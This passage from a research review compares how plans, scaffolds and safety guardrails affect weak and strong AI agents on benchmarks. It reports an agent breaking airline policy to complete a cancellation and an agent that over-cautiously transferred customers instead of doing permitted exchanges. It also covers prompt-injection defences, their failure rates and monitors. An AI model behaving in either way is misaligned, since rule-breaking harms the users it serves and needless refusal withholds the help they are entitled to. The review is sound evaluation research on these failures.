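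When the Nebius and Nex-N1 models wrote a plan before editing any code, their scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by 1.8 to 2.4 points. Qwen3-Coder-30B improved from 42.8% to 48.2% in Claude Code with its own plan, and to 57.8% with a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Plans by Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model than Sonnet, raised its score only to between 54.2% and 56.0%. The researchers suggest that Opus's plans may have assumed more reasoning ability than Qwen had. Some of the gain from planning may come from extra reading, because the planning phase allowed up to 500 turns for exploring the code on top of the 100 turns for the repair.

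The planning turn stopped helping Qwen3-Coder-30B after the researchers trained the model on the planning phases of 576 successful runs. It then solved 53.8% of issues without a planning turn and 53.2% with one, apparently because it had learned what the turn used to add. But when the training also included the repair work that followed each plan, the planning turn still added three points.

### Sticking to a poor plan

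Agents often receive a plan only as advice in the prompt, but they can still follow it for too long. SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, tells the model to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which they removed, reordered or extended this plan. In some runs, the agent wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept changing the patch, which never passed the test. When the researchers removed the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

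Such cases were rare. Of the 497 issues, each of the four models solved between 11 and 34 without the plan that it had not solved with it. Repeated runs reduced this to between 4 and 16 issues, or 1% to 3% of the total, that a model reliably solved only without the plan. That is below the 5% at which the imposed plan starts to harm the stronger model in the ten-step illustration. All four models solved fewer issues overall without the plan. The true harm may be even smaller, because Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the fixes in training, which would explain how they solved those issues without a test.

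A plan that left out the reproduction or validation step generally hurt performance more than having no plan at all. Adding steps could also hurt. When the plan required DeepSeek-V3 to run the project's existing tests first, it solved fewer issues, seemingly because the long output drew its attention away from the bug. These models were not the strongest available in 2026, so the study provides little evidence about how often a standard plan obstructs a frontier model.

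Reminders of a plan may affect newer models differently. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates. In *Lessons from Building Claude Code*, Thariq (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, describes nearly the same technique. Anthropic gave early models a to-do list and reminded them of their goal every five turns to keep them on track. Thariq reports that the list limited later models, because the reminders led them to stick to it when they should have revised it, and Anthropic replaced it with a more flexible task tool. The account gives no measurements, but METR has also observed Opus 4.5 clinging to a plan.

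### Overhead and the parts that Anthropic removed

Planning calls, handovers and checks use time and tokens, which leaves less of a fixed budget for the task itself. This is true even when they don't improve a strong model's results. The overhead depends on the scaffold's design. The complete plans that Otani and colleagues tested typically needed only a third to a half as many tokens as step-by-step work, because the scaffold called the model less often.

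Wu and colleagues also tested planning directly. In an earlier version of their robot scaffold, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 65.0% of runs when it planned as it went. Adding a separate planning call that divided the task into subtasks raised the average time from 13.9 to 16.5 minutes with no visible benefit. The success rate fell to 61.7%, a difference of two runs out of 60 that could easily be chance.

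*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes how Anthropic simplified a scaffold for building whole applications as its models improved. The original version ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to stop early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. The scaffold therefore cleared the context between sessions and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this tendency, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same example to argue that developers should often question a scaffold's assumptions about what a model cannot do.

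The version for Opus 4.5 had three roles. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator clicked through the running application and sent faulty work back. Rajasekaran asked both this scaffold and a single agent to build a tool for making retro video games. The scaffold cost over 20 times as much, but its game worked, whereas the single agent's game did not respond to input.

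When Opus 4.6 arrived, he removed components one at a time, after cutting many at once had lowered quality and left him unsure which ones mattered. He dropped the sprints because the new model could work coherently for over two hours without them. He kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. He moved the evaluator from the end of each sprint to the end of the run. It had become unnecessary for work that the model did reliably, but it still caught gaps, such as a music program's recording button that captured no sound.

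A mistake in the technical details of an imposed plan can carry through into everything built on them. To avoid this, Rajasekaran told the planner from the start to specify what the application should do and leave the technical details to the generator.

Rajasekaran's account relies on one developer's judgment of a few runs, without scores or repeated trials. It also shows only that some components had become unnecessary. Dropping the sprints saved time and money, but he does not report that they had made Opus 4.6's work worse.

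### Supplied procedures that still help strong models

If strong models can work out good procedures for themselves, giving them one should add little. Rodionov (2026) tested this in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* with two versions of an agent built on OpenAI's Codex that differed in a single instruction. The baseline instruction was to continue until the task was finished. The "stop-and-report" instruction was to stop and report when the model hit a problem or was unsure. A script replied to the report without any person reading it. The reply reminded the model of its goal, suggested rereading the task description if needed, and instructed it to carry on.

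On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games with unstated rules, Rodionov also tested two scaffolds that were more directive. The first added scripted resets to stop-and-report, so a program restarted lost games and the model was told not to restart them itself. The second was specialised for ARC-AGI-3. It organised records by level and attempt, managed resets and required a written description of how the game works, but supplied no rules or solutions. Scores depend on how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it needed compared with people.

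| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted resets | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra-high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The success of stop-and-report is compatible with the claim that imposed plans constrain strong models, because the model still chooses its own method. The scripted resets are harder to reconcile with that claim. They took a decision away from GPT-5.6-sol, which already had the reset rule in its task description, and still raised its score by about 7 points at extra-high effort and 2 at maximum. The specialised scaffold gave the strongest configuration the smallest gain, 8.3 points, but that configuration had only 10.4 points left to gain. The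 scaffold closed about four-fifths of that gap, compared with about a third for GPT-5.5 at high effort.

The benefit varied between benchmarks. On AGI Maze, stop-and-report improved the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol gained 2.3 points at extra-high effort but lost 1.5 at maximum, or four fewer successes in 267 runs. The gains on the ARC-AGI-3 games also required more computation. At maximum effort, the specialised scaffold cost about 1.7 times as much as the baseline, and Rodionov could not separate the value of the procedures from that of the extra reasoning.

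Strict requirements can also make an agent explore more widely. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, agents had ten rounds to improve a method for selecting training data. Without such requirements, they mostly adjusted details such as the proportions of different sources. In one session, Claude Opus 4.7 tried a new kind of method in only two of the ten rounds. Optional strategy guides and research papers did not fix this, but a scaffold that required the agent to cite, implement and adapt a published method in every round did. The agent using that scaffold found a selection method that beat strong published ones with a tenth of the data.

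## What safety scaffolds did to weak and strong models

Safety scaffolds are meant to control what an agent does, but as a side effect they can improve or worsen its performance. For example, forcing an agent to look up an order before changing it may prevent a mistake, while setting its actions before it has read anything may cause one. The scaffolds that researchers have tested on several models differ in who writes the plan, how far the agent may depart from it and what counts as success, and these differences explain the results better than the strength of the model does.

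### How Soteria proves that a plan follows the rules

To check plans and tool calls against the airline's policy, Soteria needs the policy as formulas. For the rule about flown flights, He and colleagues use a formula that amounts to

for every cancel(r) there is a check(r) such that check(r) comes before cancel(r) and finds no flown flights,

where r is the reservation.

The verifier logs the calls that the agent would make on each path through the plan and tests the formula against the log. A plan that omits the check fails because the log for some path contains a cancellation but no check. The verifier also tests whether the conditions at each branch cover every case, as "booked at most 24 hours ago" and "booked more than 24 hours ago" do, to rule out plans that get stuck. A sub-plan, such as the one for refunds, enters the proof as a single step with stated conditions before and after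 it, so the planner can combine sub-plans without re-examining their steps.

The monitor applies the same formulas during the run, so the agent can leave the plan as long as it breaks no rule. For example, if the customer asks about a second booking during a cancellation, the agent can look it up. Soteria also has a strict mode that blocks every call outside the plan, but the results below come from the permissive mode.

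### Raw and compliant completion

He and colleagues tested four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs that involve files, documents and a command line. The comparison agent had the same tools and received the policy as text, but had no guardrails.

In one airline task, a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The unguarded agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. The benchmark gave the agent full credit. The task therefore counts towards raw completion, the share of tasks finished whether or not the agent broke a rule, but not towards compliant completion, the share finished with no rule broken. Soteria's agents broke no rules, so their two scores are equal.

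| Tasks | Model | Raw, unguarded | Compliant, unguarded | Soteria | Change in raw | Change in compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 | +12.0 | +26.0 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 | +10.0 | +34.0 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | +12.0 | +40.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 | +24.0 | +36.0 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 | +7.9 | +14.9 |
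| | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 34.2 | 45.6 | +7.9 | +11.4 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 | +17.5 | +24.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 | +36.9 | +43.9 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 0.0 | +9.3 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 2.3 | 16.3 | +2.3 | +14.0 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 | −7.0 | +4.6 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | −11.6 | +7.0 |

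The four models rank in the same order by unguarded raw completion on all three benchmarks, so it is clear which are weak and which are strong. The airline and retail results are the opposite of the claim. Opus, the strongest model, gained the most raw completion, and its change was 12 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini's on airline and 29 points higher on retail.

Toolathlon fits the claim better. The two weaker models' scores changed by at most one task (2.3 points), while Haiku lost three tasks and Opus lost five. But even if those five were the only tasks on which Opus's outcome changed, a shift that one-sided would happen by chance about 6% of the time. No weak model gained more than one task, so the results give some support only to the part of the claim about strong models.

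Compliant completion, meaning tasks finished without breaking a rule, rose for every model on every benchmark. On Toolathlon, Opus finished 13 tasks without Soteria but broke a rule in eight of them. With Soteria, it finished eight tasks and broke no rules, so its total completions fell by five but its compliant completions rose by three.

Soteria's monitor enforces the same formulas that the compliant score uses to define a violation. Zero violations therefore confirm that the monitor works, but they don't independently measure the agents' conduct. Many of the Toolathlon rules are also procedural, such as listing a folder before writing to it or reading a file back afterwards, so an agent that breaks them may still produce the right file and do no harm.

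### Why Opus gained so much on the retail tasks

Opus's retail result comes largely from the unguarded agent's excessive caution. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. The agent identified the customer, found the order, looked up the product and then, after 11 calls, transferred the customer to a human. Across the retail tasks that required a database change, the unguarded Opus made the expected change in only 57%, and it transferred the customer in 23 tasks. Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when, and with it the agent made a change in every task that required one.

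The plan therefore corrected a propensity, since Opus already had the tools and information for the exchange and evidently could carry one out. This benefited a strong model, but another prompt or a higher reasoning effort might also have changed the habit. He and colleagues ran the models at low effort where they had such a setting.

The simulated customers in the airline and retail tests also complicate the comparison between weak and strong models. He and colleagues used the same language model for the customer as for the agent, so GPT-5.4-mini served a customer played by GPT-5.4-mini. If a weak simulated customer gives confused answers, a better plan for the agent cannot fix them, and the weak models' gains may be smaller for that reason.

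In conversations, Soteria also wrote a new plan each time the customer replied, so the plan could take new facts into account. A Toolathlon task has no customer, so the agent works from one plan made at the start. That plan can branch but cannot return to an earlier step, which suits a refund better than a long search through files. The average cost of an Opus run rose from $0.37 to $0.64 on retail but fell from $0.97 to $0.43 on Toolathlon. The Toolathlon runs may have been cheaper because the plan removed wasted steps, or because the agent stopped before it had solved the harder tasks.

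### Separating the plan from the monitor

He and colleagues added Soteria's components one at a time for two of the four models on the airline tasks, where each task counts for two points.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, raw | GPT-5.4-mini, compliant | Gemini 3 Flash, raw | Gemini 3 Flash, compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 48 | 34 | 52 | 28 |
| Unverified plan | 54 | 44 | 58 | 32 |
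| With verification | 56 | 46 | 56 | 32 |
| With sub-plans | 54 | 50 | 62 | 38 |
| With monitor (full Soteria) | 60 | 60 | 62 | 62 |

The plan, in its various forms, raised compliant completion by 16 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 10 for Gemini. Adding the monitor raised it by another 10 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 24 for Gemini. The monitor left Gemini's raw completion unchanged, so all of that 24-point gain came from turning rule-breaking successes into compliant ones.

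An unverified plan apparently guided the agent about as well as one proven to obey the rules. Verification raised raw completion by one task for one model and lowered it by one task for the other. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini ended 65 of 68 planning turns with a verified plan, up from 38 of 60, but its raw completion fell by one task.

A monitor without a plan may be enough for a weak model. Over five runs on the airline tasks, with a smaller budget for planning retries, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50.8% compliant completion with Soteria, 48.0% with AgentSpec (which checks calls against rules and has no plan), and 35.2% unguarded. The confidence intervals for Soteria and AgentSpec overlap.

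There is no such breakdown for Opus, but the AgentSpec results provide indirect evidence. AgentSpec lowered Opus's raw completion slightly on the airline tasks, from 64.0% to 62.0%, and more on retail, from 53.5% to 44.7%. The large gains under Soteria must therefore come mostly from the plan, unless Soteria's monitor gives much better feedback than AgentSpec's. On Toolathlon, three guardrails that impose no plan cut Opus's raw completion from 30.2% to between 20.9% and 27.9%. Blocked calls could therefore explain most of the fall to 18.6% under Soteria, and the one Soteria result that supports the claim may have little to do with planning.

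### A monitor with no plan

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor on a wider range of models. Their system, Agent-C, records the agent's calls and uses a logic solver to check each new one against formal rules. If an open-weight model starts to write a forbidden call, Agent-C backs up and makes the model rewrite the part that breaks the rule. Closed-model providers do not expose enough of the generation process for this, so for those models Agent-C rejects the finished call and prompts the model again. The table gives compliant completion on an earlier version of the airline and retail benchmarks.

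| Model | Retail, unguarded | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, unguarded | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5 | 52.8 | 14.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5 | 53.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 42.0 | 43.5 |

The small models gained 18 to 35 points and the large ones fewer than five. The interaction is strongly negative, but Agent-C did not lower any model's score. It behaves like the check with retries in the ten-step illustration.

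Scoring by compliant completion exaggerates the contrast between the models. Unguarded, Qwen3-8B broke a rule in 76.5% of the retail tasks, so its score could not exceed 23.5% however many tasks it finished. Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in only 7%. Agent-C removes this limit for both models, which gave the weaker one far more room to improve. Kamath and colleagues do not report raw completion, so it is unclear how many more tasks the small models finished. The difference in enforcement methods between open and closed models matters less. When Agent-C used its closed-model method on Qwen3-8B, the model scored 36.5% on the retail tasks, still 25 points above its unguarded score.

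These results also suggest that Opus 4.6 started from an unusually low baseline in the Soteria experiment, which left the plan a lot of room to improve its performance. Sonnet 4.5, an older model, reached 76.5% compliant completion on retail tasks with no guardrail, compared with Opus's 46.5%. However, the two experiments used different benchmark versions and different simulated customers, since Kamath and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 as the customer for every agent.

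People can also impose rules on the material an agent works with. In *Steerability via constraints*, strict coding conventions and a documentation tool helped a small reviewer model find 10 of 11 planted backdoors in a codebase, up from 6. The study did not include a strong model for comparison.

### Defences that rely on the model's own plan or policy

In Soteria and Agent-C, people wrote or checked the rules. Several defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, instead rely on a plan or policy that the model writes for each task:

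- In CaMeL, the model turns the request into a program before it sees any outside data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.
- In Progent, the model writes a policy that states which calls to permit, and updates it as the task proceeds.
- In IPIGuard, the model draws up a graph of the tool calls that the task needs.
- In DRIFT, the model writes an expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments, and a validator compares later calls with both.

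In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested all four on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks involving email, Slack, banking and travel. They also tested CapLite, their own defence, in which ordinary code derives the policy from the tool descriptions. The model still has to plan, because it must commit to every tool call that changes something before reading any results.

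The table shows average completion without attacks. The last three columns divide the models into groups of five by their scores with no defence.

| Defence | All 15 models | Five weakest | Middle five | Five strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 31.3 | 60.4 | 86.4 |
| Progent | 43.8 | 23.1 | 39.8 | 68.5 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1 | 28.0 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| DRIFT | 35.7 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 56.7 |
| CapLite | 28.1 | 20.8 | 28.4 | 35.0 |
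| CaMeL | 24.9 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 32.4 |

Every defence lowered every group's average completion score. The strongest models lost more points than the weakest, but they also started with higher scores. Their losses ranged from 18 points under Progent to 54 under CaMeL. Neither group consistently lost a larger share of its original score. Under IPIGuard, the weakest group kept 89% of its score and the strongest kept 57%, while under Progent the strongest kept slightly more, at 79% against 74%.

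IPIGuard raised the scores of four models by one to five points, and DRIFT raised two by four and six points. Most of these models were weak, which fits the claim, but one point is about one task and Xu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the smaller gains may be chance. The losses among strong models are much too large to be chance. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 93.8% to 39.2% under IPIGuard and to 32.0% under CaMeL.

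Xu and colleagues explain the damage by how each defence uses the model's text. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the text determines which actions are allowed. If the model makes a mistake, the defence can fail open and permit an action it should have blocked. At least one attack succeeded on 14 of the 15 models under Progent, 13 under IPIGuard and 11 under DRIFT. In CaMeL, the text is the program that carries out the task. An error in it makes the defence fail closed, so the agent does nothing and the task fails. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but on eight models more than 15% of runs ended without a working program. With Granite-4.2-8B, the figure was 68%, because the model often returned no code.

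A policy that fails open can also block too much. In the attacked runs, Progent's policies blocked between 25% and 77% of the calls agents made to change something, depending on the model. Without attacks, task completion fell by almost 16 points.

Stronger models did not write clearly better plans or policies. Across the 15 models, no failure rate had a statistically significant correlation with capability, and the largest correlation was 0.33 in absolute value. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate trend could have gone undetected. Within the Gemma 4 family, however, the share of CaMeL runs without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest.

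Working well in an ordinary tool loop evidently takes a different skill from the one CaMeL requires. Qwen3.5-4B completed 90.7% of tasks with no defense and 24.7% with CaMeL. Soteria also requires a plan in an unfamiliar language, but a bad plan doesn't stop the work or let a forbidden action through, because the agent can continue under the monitor.

CapLite's ablation suggests that completion fell mainly because the scaffold made tasks depend on a plan, and these small models planned badly. Eight of the models completed an average of 47.2% of tasks undefended and 25.6% with CapLite. Removing the component that blocks calls raised completion only to 31.2%, so most of the loss came from the rest of the structure. Letting the planner add actions after reading the results helped even less, raising completion to 27.7%. In 43% of the failed tasks, the committed plan had missing or wrong actions,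 and most of those plans contained no action that would change anything.

### Changing the planner

If a poor planner causes the losses, a better one should reduce them. *IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using different models for planning and execution. The planner writes the graph of tool calls from the user's request and marks any arguments it cannot know yet, such as a hotel's address. The executor works through the graph in order and fills in the missing arguments from earlier results. It may add calls that only read information, but not calls that change anything.

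The table gives completion without attacks on AgentDojo for models from 2024 and 2025.

| Executor | Planner: Qwen2.5-7B | Planner: GPT-4o-mini | Planner: GPT-4o | Planner: o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 69.1 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 73.2 |

A stronger planner raised the score of the weak executor, Qwen2.5-7B, by about 16 points. A weak planner lowered GPT-4o's score by the same amount compared with GPT-4o planning for itself. This table therefore shows both effects in the claim, but they come from the planner's quality. An imposed plan helps an executor weaker than the planner and hurts a stronger one. Beyond a certain level, a better planner added little. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better executing its own plans than those of GPT-4o or o4-mini, although a gap of three or four tasks may be chance.

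With an adequate planner, the structure barely reduced task completion. GPT-4o-mini completed 67.0% of tasks under IPIGuard in the main comparison and 68.0% undefended, whereas the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested lost 19 points on average. This result depended on letting the executor add read-only calls. Without that freedom, GPT-4o-mini completed 51.5% of tasks, compared with 69.1% in the matching run that had it. For example, a user may ask the agent to reply in the channel where a colleague mentioned a coffee mug. The plan cannot specify in advance how many channels the agent will have to read, so the executor must be able to open more as it goes.

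The planner matters even more when the executor has less to decide. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer. A planner that never sees the screen writes a complete program, which calls a vision model for tasks such as locating a button or checking for a cookie notice. The planner has to anticipate whatever might appear. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL programs on AgentDojo.

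The paper reports that performance improves by up to 19% for small models, while frontier models retain up to 57% of theirs. These two headline figures measure different things, though they resemble the claim about weak and strong models.

The 19% increase is relative. UITars-1.5-7B completed 24.4% of tasks without the defence and 29.0% with the defence and three attempts per task. On the same measure, it scored 22.0% with the defence and a single attempt, slightly below its undefended score.

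The 57% comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks, which appear from the counts to be the ones it had solved without the defence. With the defence, it solved 62 of them in up to five attempts and 31 in one attempt. A test on tasks that a model has already solved can show only losses. UITars, the smaller model, solved 39 of its own set of 60 such tasks in up to five attempts and 25 in one. It therefore kept a larger share, but its tasks were easier.

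A fairer comparison uses the same tasks for every executor. On UITars's 60 tasks, UITars solved 65.0% in up to five attempts, the larger OpenCUA-32B solved 66.7%, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 68.3%. In this scaffold, the executor mainly reports what is on the screen, so Sonnet could not use most of its advantage. The choice of planner mattered more. On a subset of 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, the most of the nine planners. Weaker planners tended to leave out fallback branches for unexpected screens.

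Instructions to the planner had the largest effect. Foerster and colleagues told it to observe the screen, verify what it expected to find and then act, and added advice on routine obstacles such as cookie notices. With UITars as executor, the number of tasks solved in up to three attempts rose from 11 to 35 out of 60. The results without this guidance would have suggested that blind planning does not work for desktop tasks.

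### What decides the outcome

Poor engineering can make safety and capability appear to conflict. In *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) combined defences around Gemini 2.5 Flash. One stack of four defences cut task completion without attacks from 80% to 5%, while a stack of two left it at 77.5%. Of the 38 failures under the larger stack, 30 came from interactions between its components. For instance, a component that cleaned suspicious text could remove evidence that a later component needed to approve a legitimate call. Repairing these handovers raised completion to 35%, so neither 5% nor 35% is a fixed limit on what this model can do with defences in place.

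A strong model keeps its advantage if the scaffold leaves it difficult work to do. Under Soteria, Opus wrote the plans, revised them after each customer message and could depart from them, and it made its largest gains in those conversations. In the desktop version of CaMeL, Sonnet followed a program that another component had fixed in advance, and it scored almost the same as a 7-billion-parameter model. Weak models did best when something else handled the hard part, such as IPIGuard's stronger planners, Agent-C's formal rules or a hand-coded task network. They usually lost performance when they had to write the plan or policy themselves and the scaffold had no good way to recover from a bad one.

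The choice of score can still reverse the conclusion. Agent-C's large gains for small models are in compliant completion, which rises whenever a monitor prevents violations, even if the agent finishes no more work. The claim concerns a model's ability to do the task, which raw completion measures more closely. On raw completion, Soteria helped the strongest model most in conversations and may have hurt it on long file tasks. The defences built on model-written plans and policies mostly hurt both weak and strong models.

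## Whether the benefit of structure shrinks as models improve

Safety scaffolds usually combine planning with blocking, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of planning. Ordinary scaffolds are a better test of whether stronger models gain less from structure. The most direct comparison is Starace's preregistered study, which contradicted the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to structure.

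### Three scaffolds on GAIA

The June 2026 study uses GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web research, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace took 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of three levels, and 86 from Level 2. Five models each attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds, with their extended reasoning modes switched off.

The first scaffold is ReAct. The second is a planner-then-executor that never revises the plan. In the third, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plays three roles. The planner lists the next few steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater judges the answer. If the rater rejects it, the planner revises the plan and the actor tries again.

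The table gives the percentage of correct answers, without 314 runs that a technical fault ended early.

| Level | Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 25 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 13 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 6 |
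| | GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 4 |
| 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 |

At Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrinks as the Claude models get stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at Level 2, Opus, the strongest of the three, has the largest gap in the study, because structure raised its score from 56% to 84%.

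But Haiku's gap at Level 1 exists because planner-then-executor halved its score, to 23.4% (22.6% if the faulty runs count as failures), while Sonnet's gap reflects a benefit from structure. The sequence of 25, 13 and 3 therefore does not describe a shrinking benefit. Planner-Actor-Rater changed the Level 1 scores of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus by +2, +13 and −2 points, and their Level 2 scores by +19, +22 and +28.

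The gap also can't be negative, so it overstates small effects. For GPT-5.5 at Level 2, each of the three differences between pairs of scaffolds is compatible with zero, even though the gap's 95% interval, 2 to 13 points, excludes zero.

Haiku's collapse resembles the losses of the small models that had to commit to their own plans under CapLite. Haiku had to write a plan before it had seen anything and then follow it. When the planner could revise after the rater objected, Haiku did at least as well as in ReAct.

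### Faulty runs and unequal tools

The 314 excluded runs all came from Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library did not recognise, which ended each run. If these runs count as failures, the gain for Opus from Planner-Actor-Rater at Level 2 drops from 28 points to 14. The Claude family's gaps would then be 23, 7 and 13 at Level 1 and 20, 10 and 14 at Level 2.

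However, excluding the runs may overstate Opus's gain. The fault arose after the evaluation software had removed earlier web addresses from a long context, so it probably affected long runs more often, and long runs tend to come from hard questions. If so, the true gain for Opus is between 14 and 28 points. With or without those runs, Opus gained slightly more than Haiku, although the intervals overlap.

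The difference in tools is a bigger problem. The ReAct agent had to steer a web browser from page to page, while the other two scaffolds supplied a web search tool and a text editor. GAIA depends heavily on looking things up, so better search may explain part of the gain that appears to come from planning. At Level 2, agents made 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct, compared with 9 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 in planner-then-executor. The drop could reflect better planning, but it could also arise because a single search replaces several page visits.

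A model's score can differ a lot between two loops, even when neither uses a plan. On 15 customer-service tasks in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, three models scored 20 to 27 points lower in the benchmark's ReAct loop than in its tool-calling loop. A structured scaffold can therefore look good simply because it was compared with a poor loop.

The two structured scaffolds in the GAIA study had identical tools, so the difference between their scores reflects structure. Haiku scored 25 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater at Level 1 and 26 points higher at Level 2. For Sonnet and Opus, the two scaffolds' scores differed by less than 4 points. Gemini scored 11 points lower with Planner-Actor-Rater at Level 2, with an interval of 4 to 19.

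Whether this supports the claim about weak and strong models depends on what counts as structure. Planner-Actor-Rater has more roles and checks, and by that definition, extra structure helped the weakest model and hurt a strong one. But if structure means commitment to a fixed plan, planner-then-executor has more of it, and the result is reversed, because that commitment badly hurt Haiku and worked well for Gemini.

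### Why a strong model can gain most on hard tasks

The ten-step illustration may explain why Opus gained nothing at Level 1 and so much at Level 2. With the same check and retry, the gain is largest, at about 22 points, for a model that finishes around 30% of tasks in the bare loop, and smaller for weaker and stronger models.

Harder tasks move every model down this curve. In the table, the task gets longer while the two models and the check stay the same. Each cell gives the success rate first without the check, then with it.

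| Steps in the task | Weaker model (90% per step) | Stronger model (99% per step) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% to 56.8% | 90.4% to 95.1% | −17 points |
| 20 | 12.2% to 32.3% | 81.8% to 90.4% | −12 points |
| 50 | 0.5% to 5.9% | 60.5% to 77.6% | +12 points |
| 100 | 0.0% to 0.3% | 36.6% to 60.3% | +23 points |

The interaction between model strength and scaffolding changes sign with task length, even when the models and the scaffold stay the same. A study with only ten-step tasks would conclude that stronger models benefit less from the scaffold, and one with only hundred-step tasks would conclude the opposite.

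Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found such a reversal between types of programming work. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-swe-agent, the minimal command-line scaffold, and in OpenCode, a full product. On 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the oldest, R1, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% of issues in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-swe-agent.

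On two benchmarks of more open-ended work, only the stronger models consistently benefited. One of these is ProgramBench, in which the agent has to write a whole program from scratch. On its full set of 200 tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5.

The ten-step curve does not fully explain this result. At 34%, V4-Pro was close to the point of greatest gain on SWE-bench Pro, so OpenCode had plenty of room to help. Its vanishing advantage therefore looks like a real decline in the scaffold's value. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong model can handle such repairs with simple tools, perhaps because developers train models on this kind of task.

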